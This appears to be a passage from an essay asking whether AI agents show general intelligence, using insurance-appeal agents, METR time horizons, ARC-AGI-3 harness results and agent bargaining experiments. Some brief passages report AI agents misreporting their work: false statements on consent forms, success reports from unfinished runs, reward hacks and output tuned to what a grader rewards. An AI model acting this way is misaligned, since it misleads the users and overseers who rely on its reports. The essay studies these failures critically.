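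If the answers still conflict, the agent has to consider what information each source is likely to have and how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary request for approval causes a delay of a few days, while a missing approval could leave the patient with the whole bill. The agent can therefore ask the doctor to request approval anyway, and it can keep dated copies of both answers.

Taking a majority vote among the channels is not safe. In Kearney's example, the phone representative, the portal and the X12 reply all indicate that a patient has coverage, and the provider treats the patient. The insurer later denies the claim because the patient had no coverage at the time. Kearney recommends treating every answer as provisional. He gives no figures for how often such contradictions occur.

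### A wrong denial

Suppose the insurer denies the scan because it has no record of physiotherapy, although the doctor sent the notes. The patient has 180 days to file an internal appeal, according to HealthCare.gov. The insurer then has 30 days to decide if the patient hasn't yet had the scan, and 60 days if the patient has (KFF, *Marketplace Basics*, 2025).

After a second refusal, the patient can ask for an external review, typically within four months, according to HHS. HealthCare.gov's *External review* page says the review costs the patient at most $25 and links to a form for appointing a representative. Triage Cancer's *Internal vs. External Appeals* says that the reviewer decides within 45 days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, and that the decision binds the insurer.

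The agent can look up all these dates, but it needs judgement to decide whether the missing notes are the real obstacle and what evidence would change the result. It also has to remember that the insurer saves money when a patient gives up. PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* reports that fewer than 1% of people with denied in-network claims in 2023 tried to appeal.

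Insurers' use of AI makes their decisions harder to understand. Executives at UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna say that AI doesn't deny care. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for healthcare providers, agrees that this is technically true, but says that software selects which requests get extra scrutiny, using criteria that insurers often keep secret and can change. "We're pitching to a black box," she says in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Her clients' financial interests conflict with insurers', but the secrecy she describes would also be a problem for a patient's agent.

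### What each side already uses

Tools for patients mostly help with explanations and letters. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, generates appeal letters for free, and Triage Cancer's *Triage Health Appeals Navigator* uses Counterforce's technology to guide patients through an appeal. Sheer Health is one of several companies that help patients get claims paid and understand their bills (Vollers, 2025, *AI vs. AI*). A tool that only drafts a letter isn't an agent in the narrow sense.

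Claimable charges $50 a case and covers 28 conditions. The company reports that about three in four users get their denials reversed, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. There is no comparison group of similar patients who wrote their own appeals, so the figure does not show how much the software contributed. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* describes an 11-page appeal to UnitedHealthcare, written with Claimable's help, that invokes the 72-hour deadline, requests the full claim file and demands a named specialist who had no part in the original denial.

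Insurers use AI on their phone lines. A UnitedHealth chatbot gave the first response to more than 65 million calls in 2024, according to *Health plan customer service reps have AI in their ear* in Becker's Hospital Review. At Humana, a tool summarises calls and finds information for 20,000 human staff. *How insurers are leveraging AI agents*, also from Becker's, describes Oswell, an Oscar Health agent meant to deal with both members and healthcare providers.

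Providers have their own AI callers and assistants. Amazon's Connect Health can verify a patient's identity in conversation, and a preview feature checks insurance while booking an appointment, according to AHA's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026). SuperDial, a company whose agents phone insurers for providers' billing teams, claims more than 10 million completed calls, some of them to insurers' automated voice systems. According to its press release, published as Business News This Week's *SuperDial has made ten million calls between providers and payers*, successful requests take about four minutes per call attempt with an automated system and 17 minutes or more with a person. These averages leave out failed requests, so they don't show which route succeeds more often. The automated systems may also get easier questions.

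SuperDial's calls are the closest known case to the scan example. No documented case has turned up of a patient's own agent settling a coverage question with an insurer's agent. Some companies connect the two sides without any conversation. TechTarget's *Abridge partners with Availity for AI-powered prior authorizations* explains that Abridge, which makes software for doctors' notes, feeds information from the patient's visit into a system that applies the insurer's criteria. UnitedHealth subsidiaries have filed patents for technology that could write prior authorisation requests, decide them, appeal denials and review the appeals. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, which summarises an advocacy group's report on the patents, says they do not prove that anyone uses the technology.

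There is little independent evidence of results. LA Times Studios' *Athelas Claims a First in Agentic Practice Management* found no peer-reviewed study of how agent-run billing software affects the accuracy of claims. In early 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute gathered leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies to discuss AI on both sides of prior authorisation. They agreed that AI had lowered costs for individual organisations, but they had no evidence that it had lowered the average cost per claim, according to TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts*. Some worried that each side would create more work for the other.

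### A script with the same results

A script written by programmers and a general agent could each handle the same 1,000 enquiries to five insurers, settle the same 950 and fail on the same 50. The script would send the eligibility query, find the procedure in a table, fill in a form it was programmed to handle and, after a denial, file a standard appeal.

Because the results are identical, they can't tell us which system is general. Four changes to the cases would help to separate the two.

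An unfamiliar insurer is one such change. The script has no entry for a sixth company, so it stops, while a general agent should be able to find the right policy, the right form and someone to ask. Training can improve a model's performance on familiar systems. Bedi and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, an open model, on 100 of their tasks and tested it on the other 35. Its success rate rose by 23 percentage points to 40%, about five tasks more than the best general-purpose model completed. But the test tasks used the same simulated systems as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the trained model could handle a third insurer's portal.

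The insurer might also redesign its form, rename "member ID" as "subscriber number" and add a required question. A script that relies on the old layout would fail, while a general agent could read the new labels. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such changes.

The insurer's agent might also mislead, for example by claiming that the deadline for an appeal passed after 60 days. The script records this and closes the case. A general agent should compare the claim with the 180 days in the federal rules and object. *HealthAdminBench* can't test this because no party in it deliberately withholds information in conversation, as *CHI-Bench* (2026) points out. Negotiation adds further demands, since even an honest counterpart may want a different result.

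A patient's wishes can also conflict with their interests. A patient in a hurry may tell the agent to send the insurer a complete medical history when two pages of physiotherapy notes would be enough. A script would send everything, but a good agent would explain that the rest is unnecessary and private, and let the patient decide.

A script with a few more rules could handle any of these changes that its programmer knows about in advance. A fair test would therefore use changes that the builders of the script and the agent have not seen. It would also count any help the builders give afterwards, because if a programmer has to repair the script for every new insurer, the script has not learned to deal with new insurers by itself.

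Vasudevan and colleagues came close to this comparison by giving two models a route through each case that was known to work, as a script would have. The share of runs that achieved every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The models still had to write their requests in ordinary language, but no longer had to work out whom to contact and in what order. For these two models, finding the route was most of the difficulty. A high success rate is therefore weaker evidence of general ability if the developer supplied the routes.

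Better standards have a similar effect. If an API lists the covered services and the required documents, an agent doesn't have to search the insurer's policies for them, and if a denial comes with a specific reason, the agent doesn't have to guess why. Agents will succeed more often and need less intelligence to do it. SuperDial is already moving in this direction and plans to phone an insurer only when no electronic channel has the answer.

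This will make it harder to compare results over time. If agents settle more enquiries in 2027 than in 2026, the reason may be better models or the new APIs. One way to check is to compare enquiries that the federal rule covers with those it doesn't. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* explains that the rule does not apply to drugs, employer plans or original Medicare. If success rises for scans but not for drugs, the APIs are probably the reason.

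Standards won't settle every case, because a correctly formatted message can still be false. As easy enquiries move to APIs, contradictions and disputes may make up more of the agents' work, so their success rate could fall even while the models improve.

### How errors compound

Suppose the whole case takes *n* steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and an error in one step makes an error in another no more or less likely, the chance of finishing the case is

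$$P = p^n$$

If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, it completes 67% of cases (0.98^20). At 99.5% per step, it completes 90%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the number of completed cases, without any new ability.

In *HealthAdminBench*, tasks had 12.6 parts on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 82.8% of the parts right. If its errors were independent, it would have completed roughly 9% of tasks, but the results by task type imply that it completed about 27%. Some of this gap arises because tasks differ in length and short ones are easier to complete. Errors probably also cluster, with one misunderstanding ruining several parts of the same task.

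Checking can change the result even more. Suppose an agent detects a share *c* of its errors and gets one new attempt at each of those steps, with the same chance of success as before. The probability of finishing becomes

$$P = \bigl(p + (1-p)\,c\,p\bigr)^n$$

With 98% accuracy per step and three quarters of errors detected, the agent finishes 90% of 20-step cases instead of 67%.

This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, but evidence from *BABA-Bench* suggests it often isn't. When a model lacked a necessary permission in one attempt at a case, it usually made a permission error in another attempt as well. In the scooter case, all 16 runs that achieved the patient's goals included the same false statement on a consent form. Asking the same model to try again would have helped little. Asking the patient would have been a better check, because he knew what he had agreed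 to.

Agents also have to notice when something is wrong, and they often don't. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 32% of the final reports that clearly claimed success came from runs with unfinished work. Bedi and colleagues observed that agents rarely went back to an earlier step to recover missing information, as a person would. Some mistakes, such as sending medical records to the wrong clinic, can't be undone.

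Two agents with the same success rate can therefore have different abilities. An agent that makes an error in 0.5% of steps and never recovers finishes about 90% of 20-step cases, and so does one that makes an error in 2% of steps but repairs three quarters of its errors. If the insurer redesigns its form and both agents begin to make more errors, the success rate of the agent that can detect and repair them will probably fall less.

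## Whether success on long tasks shows general ability

Some agents now finish jobs that would take a skilled person days. The argument that this shows general ability has three premises:

1. Agents complete long and varied tasks.
2. Such tasks need general ability.
3. The agents don't succeed merely because developers trained them on the same kind of task, or because people built the difficult part into the harness.

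If all three are true, a narrow system would rarely succeed where these agents do, so their success is good evidence that they are not narrow.

### How METR measures a long task

Most of the data on task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than the agent's running time, which may be only minutes.

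METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for *reward hacks*, in which an agent gets the score without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success $P$ to the human time $t$. One way to write such a curve is

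$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h \times 4^{-1/b}$. If $b$ is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of only 4 hours, and by the same formula its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

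*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the METR report finds that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. Going from 110 minutes to a 40-hour work week is a 22-fold increase in about 17 months, which fits a doubling time of roughly four months, although METR changed its tasks in between.

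The figures are least certain for the longest tasks. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that plausible horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, ranged from 5 to 66 hours. METR added longer tasks in its November update, but it estimated how long people would need for them. Astra's work week is therefore good evidence that horizons are still growing, but weaker evidence of their exact length.

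Nearly all of the tasks also involve software, so they are less varied than the premise requires. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found that horizons grew exponentially at similar rates but differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent that can do a week of programming might manage only minutes of other work.

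Results for computer use also depend on whether the tester gives credit for unfinished work. GPT-5.4's results in *HealthAdminBench* would make it seem competent at clerical work if the tester gave credit for each completed part, but not if only finished tasks counted. OpenAI describes Astra as the world's best computer use model, but even the best model may fail often.

### Trying the same task six times

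An agent with a 50% success rate might have an even chance of solving each task, or it might always solve the same half of the tasks and never solve the rest.

METR repeatedly ran an agent using GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

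The difference matters to anyone who needs the same job done repeatedly. An agent with an even chance on every task would succeed six times in a row on fewer than 2% of tasks. With METR's mixture, assuming an even chance on the variable third, it would do so on about 34%. Newer models may have a different pattern.

The consistent failures are stronger evidence against generality than the variable results. An agent that fails a task every time probably lacks something the task requires, and more attempts won't supply it. People have gaps too, but METR gave GPT-5 tasks from a few related fields, and one skilled professional could probably do most of the tasks.

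### The same agents in everyday work

AI companies' own research records show much shorter horizons than METR's tests. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

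The logistic formula can turn these rates into horizons. If the typical task in each group lies near the middle of its range, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes. Two data points allow only a rough estimate, but the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He puts Google's at about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times higher than his figure for Google.

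Part of this gap comes from how each side measures human time. METR's professionals start out knowing nothing about the project, like new hires, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when testers judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that few of the tasks penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

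Agents have also improved at everyday work. At OpenAI, their success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled after March. The company warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if staff now give agents harder work, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

Differences between types of work tell us more about generality than the average does. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor the training of a model and answered 72% of technical questions. They succeeded in only 25% of attempts to write code for running and serving models, and in 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing them. All of this is technical work at one company, much of it programming. If an agent's success at one of these jobs is a poor guide to its success at another,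 it is an even poorer guide to its success at unrelated work, such as handling an insurance appeal.

### A long task and a new one

Suppose a hospital wants to convert its billing program from one programming language to another. A programmer would need two weeks, but manuals describe every step, and the agent's model was trained on thousands of similar conversions. The hospital also receives a one-page form from an insurer with a type of question nobody there has seen. A clerk works out the answer in five minutes. The conversion takes a person far longer, but the form is the better test of whether an agent can handle something new.

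METR does not count some routine work as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault. The agent has to remember what it has tried and change its plan, and nobody could write a script that lists the faults in advance.

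Success on long tasks does show some fairly general abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. These would all help a patient's agent too. But an agent could have them and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar kind of task, so the premise that long tasks need general ability is only partly true.

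In May 2025, Gary Marcus raised a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*, arguing that the time a task takes a person is the wrong measure of its difficulty for a machine. A person can mark every "r" in "strawberry" within seconds, yet language models of the time were known to fail at such tasks.

A later statistical analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), partly supports him. Fithian examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. An improvement from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time. Human time is therefore a reasonable guide to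 difficulty for the long software tasks on which METR now tests the best models, but the analysis doesn't cover other kinds of work.

One model's results in July 2026 illustrated the difference between a task's length and its novelty. OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that members of the public attempted at a rate of about one every ten minutes.

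### What training can explain

Developers could hardly have trained their models on METR's exact tasks. Most of the tasks are unpublished, as Marcus acknowledges, and METR requires the companies that run open models for its tests not to keep any data from its private tasks.

Practice on the same *kind* of task is a more plausible explanation. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easiest when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Programs can do this for code and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in both. Choosing a new direction for research is harder to reward, because the result may take years and people may disagree about it.

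If agents owe their success mainly to this kind of practice, they should do worse on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR's November results fit that prediction. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has taken a post at the University of California, Berkeley, said the results did not surprise him and called for much more work on such tests.

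A defender of the agents can reply that designing an evaluation METR would use takes a specialist's skill. Most people could not do it either, and they have general intelligence. The comparison on philosophical arguments is harder to dismiss, because there the models competed directly with people.

OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness. They say that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people, and that they are better than the models at judging which ideas to test. One of them doubted that this advantage would last. Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in late November suggest that the gap had not closed. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what its user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI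 grader will reward. His post gathers users' impressions and is not a controlled test, but an agent of this kind would tend to do better on benchmarks than when acting for a patient.

People also become good at programming through practice, and nobody calls them narrow for it. But a programmer can also learn an unfamiliar game or a new job with little experience, which is the ability Chollet's ARC tests are meant to measure.

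### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a non-public set of ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's own Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also varied the model's *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much it works through a problem before it acts.

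| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, Astra writes notes during the game and carries forward only those it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary, a process called *compaction*.

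OpenAI had complained about the test's memory limits in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the then-official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see a list of recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

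OpenAI concludes that the low scores came largely from the harness. It points out that ChatGPT and Codex use the same two settings, so a test without them measures a system that customers never use. ARC Prize says its Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using that harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

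TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more critical. It reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The cause is unclear, since a model that does no private reasoning should leave little of it to preserve.

But the harness can't explain all of Astra's success. Its better memory added a lot, but so did the better model. TNW objects to a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% because the two models used different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. When Sol had preserved reasoning and compaction, it solved far less than Astra did with the same kind of help, although on a different set of games.

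The adapter contains no rules, maps or solutions for any game, and customers use the same features when writing software. Unlike the ready-made routes in *BABA-Bench*, the adapter doesn't account for an agent's success, because it only preserves discoveries that the agent still had to make.

### A person with a notebook

ARC Prize's human players had no notepad and could not run code, but they could remember earlier moves. A person who learned on the third move that a red tile opens a door still knew this on the tenth, and also remembered why they had tried that tile. Under the Standard harness, a model loses its private reasoning after each move and has to rely on written notes. The Provider Adapter is closer to ordinary memory, so it allows a fairer comparison with the human players.

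In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a path, then added others to handle combat, predict how patrols would move, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no similar tools. A fairer comparison would be with people who could use a laptop.

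Deciding what to calculate can take intelligence, even though having a calculator doesn't make someone intelligent. Astra gets credit for the maze programs because it wrote them during the game. If an OpenAI programmer had written them in advance, most of the credit would go to the programmer. METR generally gives its human professionals the same instructions and tools as the agents, which avoids much of the problem of separating an agent's ability from the help its tools give.

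Astra does depend heavily on writing things down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on problems it had to answer without written reasoning. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, a small part of a work week. The tasks were different from METR's, so comparing the figures doesn't show exactly how much written reasoning contributes. Still, a horizon of about half an hour of human work without written reasoning is longer than the same team had predicted for 2028.

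In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, raised a different objection, which is that agents don't keep learning, so a user can't tell an agent something once and expect it to remember. The ARC results only partly address this, because Astra remembered what it had learned for as long as a game lasted, while a new employee is expected to still remember it the following week.

### What the games can establish

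ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It measures efficiency by counting the actions a player needs. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. In a statement that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the result a step change in how efficiently a model learns to handle new environments.

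Winning dozens of games whose rules and goals a system has to discover for itself is stronger evidence of general ability than completing a long programming task, because a narrow system has little chance of doing it. The main doubt is whether OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games, which would make its efficiency less impressive. The action counts can't rule that out, because they measure only a player's experience within a game. Chollet's definition also includes everything the system learned beforehand.

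Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that an intelligent agent needs a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts what its actions will do, and that learning to predict text is not enough to produce one. Astra's notes look much like a small world model. In them, Astra recorded where objects were, how they affected one another, and which actions were needed and in what order, using a shorthand it invented during play. LeCun could fairly reply that a grid with fixed rules is far simpler than the physical world, where an agent has to make predictions from incomplete and noisy information.

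ARC Prize accepts a similar limit. It calls Astra's score meaningful progress toward generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have definite goals. Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, reviewed that assessment before publication.

The games also contain no one with interests of their own. The guards in the maze follow fixed rules, which Astra could write down and rely on. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR says that none of its original tasks involved other autonomous agents either, and that cooperating or competing with them would probably make the tasks harder. So neither a long time horizon nor a perfect ARC score shows how well Astra would deal with an insurer's agent.

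## Whether negotiating with another agent takes general intelligence

The guards in Astra's maze game always followed the same rules. An insurer's agent can change its behaviour in response to what it hears, and it may have reasons to keep quiet about what it knows. An agent that can deal with such a counterpart might therefore have an ability that AGI needs. The argument has four premises:

1. Another agent responds to what you do and hides some of what it knows.
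2. Doing well against it requires a model of its beliefs and aims.
3. The ability to form such models is part of general intelligence.
4. AI agents now have that ability.

Bargaining is a convenient way to test for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, because each side usually has a secret limit and the final price measures how well each did.

### What the other side's limit is worth

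In December 2025, AI agents at Anthropic negotiated the sale of a broken folding bike between the same human seller and buyer in parallel versions of the same market. The bike sold for $38 when a weaker model acted for the seller and $65 when a stronger model did.

Nobody published the two people's limits, so assume that the seller would accept no less than $30 and the buyer would pay no more than $70. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they always gain $40. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, define the seller's share of that gain as

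$$\frac{p - s}{b - s}$$

where $p$ is the price, $s$ the seller's limit and $b$ the buyer's. At $38 the seller gets 8/40, or 20% of the gain. At $65 the seller gets 35/40, or 87.5%. The buyer gets the rest.

If the seller's agent knew the buyer's limit, it could ask for $69 and keep nearly everything. Otherwise it has to guess. Suppose it may name only one price and thinks that any limit from $30 to $90 is equally likely. Its expected gain from asking for $p$ dollars is

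$$(p - 30) \times \frac{90 - p}{60}$$

The agent's average gain is highest at a price of $60, where it sells the bike half the time and gains $15 on average. An agent that knew every buyer's limit would gain $30 on average.

So a good model of the other side is valuable, but the agent can get half of that value without one. The $60 price depends only on the range of limits among buyers in general, and simple arithmetic is enough to find it. Further rounds of bargaining narrow the range, and a simple program can track that too.

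The first premise is true of most bargains, although agents sometimes reveal their secrets. In one version of the bike sale, the buyer's agent began by saying it could spend up to $100. This did little harm, because every participant had the same $100 budget.

Some rules also make it pointless to study the other side. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran auctions in which truthful bidding is optimal, with two models and 30 trials each. One model bid its exact value every time. The other usually came close but bid its exact value in only one trial. The item still went to the right bidder in every trial, so the agents could succeed without any theory of mind, and one succeeded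 even though it rarely bid the optimal amount.

### Poker and Diplomacy

In 2019, Pluribus, a system that can only play poker, beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 10,000 hands. Noam Brown of Facebook and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built it. Its success seems to count against the second premise, since a poker player who ignores what opponents know will lose.

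Pluribus first learned a basic strategy by playing against copies of itself. During a hand, it kept a probability for each of the 1,326 pairs of cards that an opponent might hold. It then searched ahead, allowing for opponents who might fold, call or raise more often than its basic strategy predicted. It also calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets would not give away its cards. In this limited way, Pluribus modelled what its opponents knew and what they could infer about it, but it could not discuss poker or play chess.

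Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played Diplomacy, a game in which seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises aren't binding, so players have to judge who will keep them. Cicero had a planning module that predicted the other players' moves and chose its own, and a language model that wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Diplomacy rewards tactics as well as persuasion, so we can't tell from the score alone how much Cicero's conversations contributed.

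In a third case, Green and Plunkett trained neural networks to bargain without language, using records of past eBay transactions. According to Bergemann and colleagues, these agents did better than people by making more aggressive opening offers and bargaining for longer.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that Pluribus and Cicero modeled other players and so confirm the second premise. But this means a narrow system can have the kind of model the premise requires, so strong play is poor evidence of generality. The designers of Pluribus knew every hand an opponent could hold, and the rules of Diplomacy fix the possible moves and what counts as winning. Bergemann and colleagues similarly argue that Cicero shows language and strategy can be combined when a game's structure gives enough support.

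Outside a game, an agent has to work out for itself what the other side might be hiding. When a patient's agent disputes an insurance claim, for example, the insurer's agent may be using an outdated policy, may have failed to open an attachment, or may have been told to delay. To consider these possibilities, the patient's agent has to know how insurers work and how software and people go wrong. This seems to require broad knowledge and reasoning. In most bargaining experiments, however, only a single number is hidden, which makes them more like poker than a disputed insurance claim.

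### How much of general intelligence this is

The definitions of AGI disagree mainly in degree about the third premise. Theory of mind counts for very little in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains but could count for more under Legg and Hutter's formula.

An otherwise capable system with no theory of mind would do badly at much human work. A teacher has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, a doctor what a patient is leaving out, and a programmer what a client meant by a vague request. Theory of mind is therefore part of AGI. But someone who reads others badly can still be generally intelligent, so AGI may need only a moderate amount of it.

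Psychologists often test for theory of mind with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief says she will look in the basket. GPT-5 earned its full marks for theory of mind on written questions, which specify whose belief matters and when to think about it. In a negotiation, the agent has to notice this for itself. People complain that GPT-6.2 Astra often misunderstands what its user wants, which suggests that even very capable models don't always notice.

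### Four markets with the same people

The bike sale comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes, and the answers became the instructions for that person's agent. A program then gave the agents turns in random order in a Slack channel.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference, and they learned which run was real only after completing a survey. The real run was one of the two that used only Opus, and people carried out the 186 deals its agents made from more than 500 listed items.

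Because models were assigned at random, the same person's results with each model can be compared. With Opus, people completed about two more deals. Their items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference could be due to chance. For the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Anthropic found that Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid an estimated $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20 and the median $12, so these differences are substantial, although far smaller than the $27 difference for the bike. These price differences could be overstated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities to trade.

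Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. These averages may cover different items, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons of the same item.

The stronger model may have done better without understanding its counterparts any better. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 because several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Simply telling Haiku to start higher might have closed much of that gap.

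Instructions to bargain aggressively, however, had no clear effect. One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted colleagues to think he was nice. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay significantly less.

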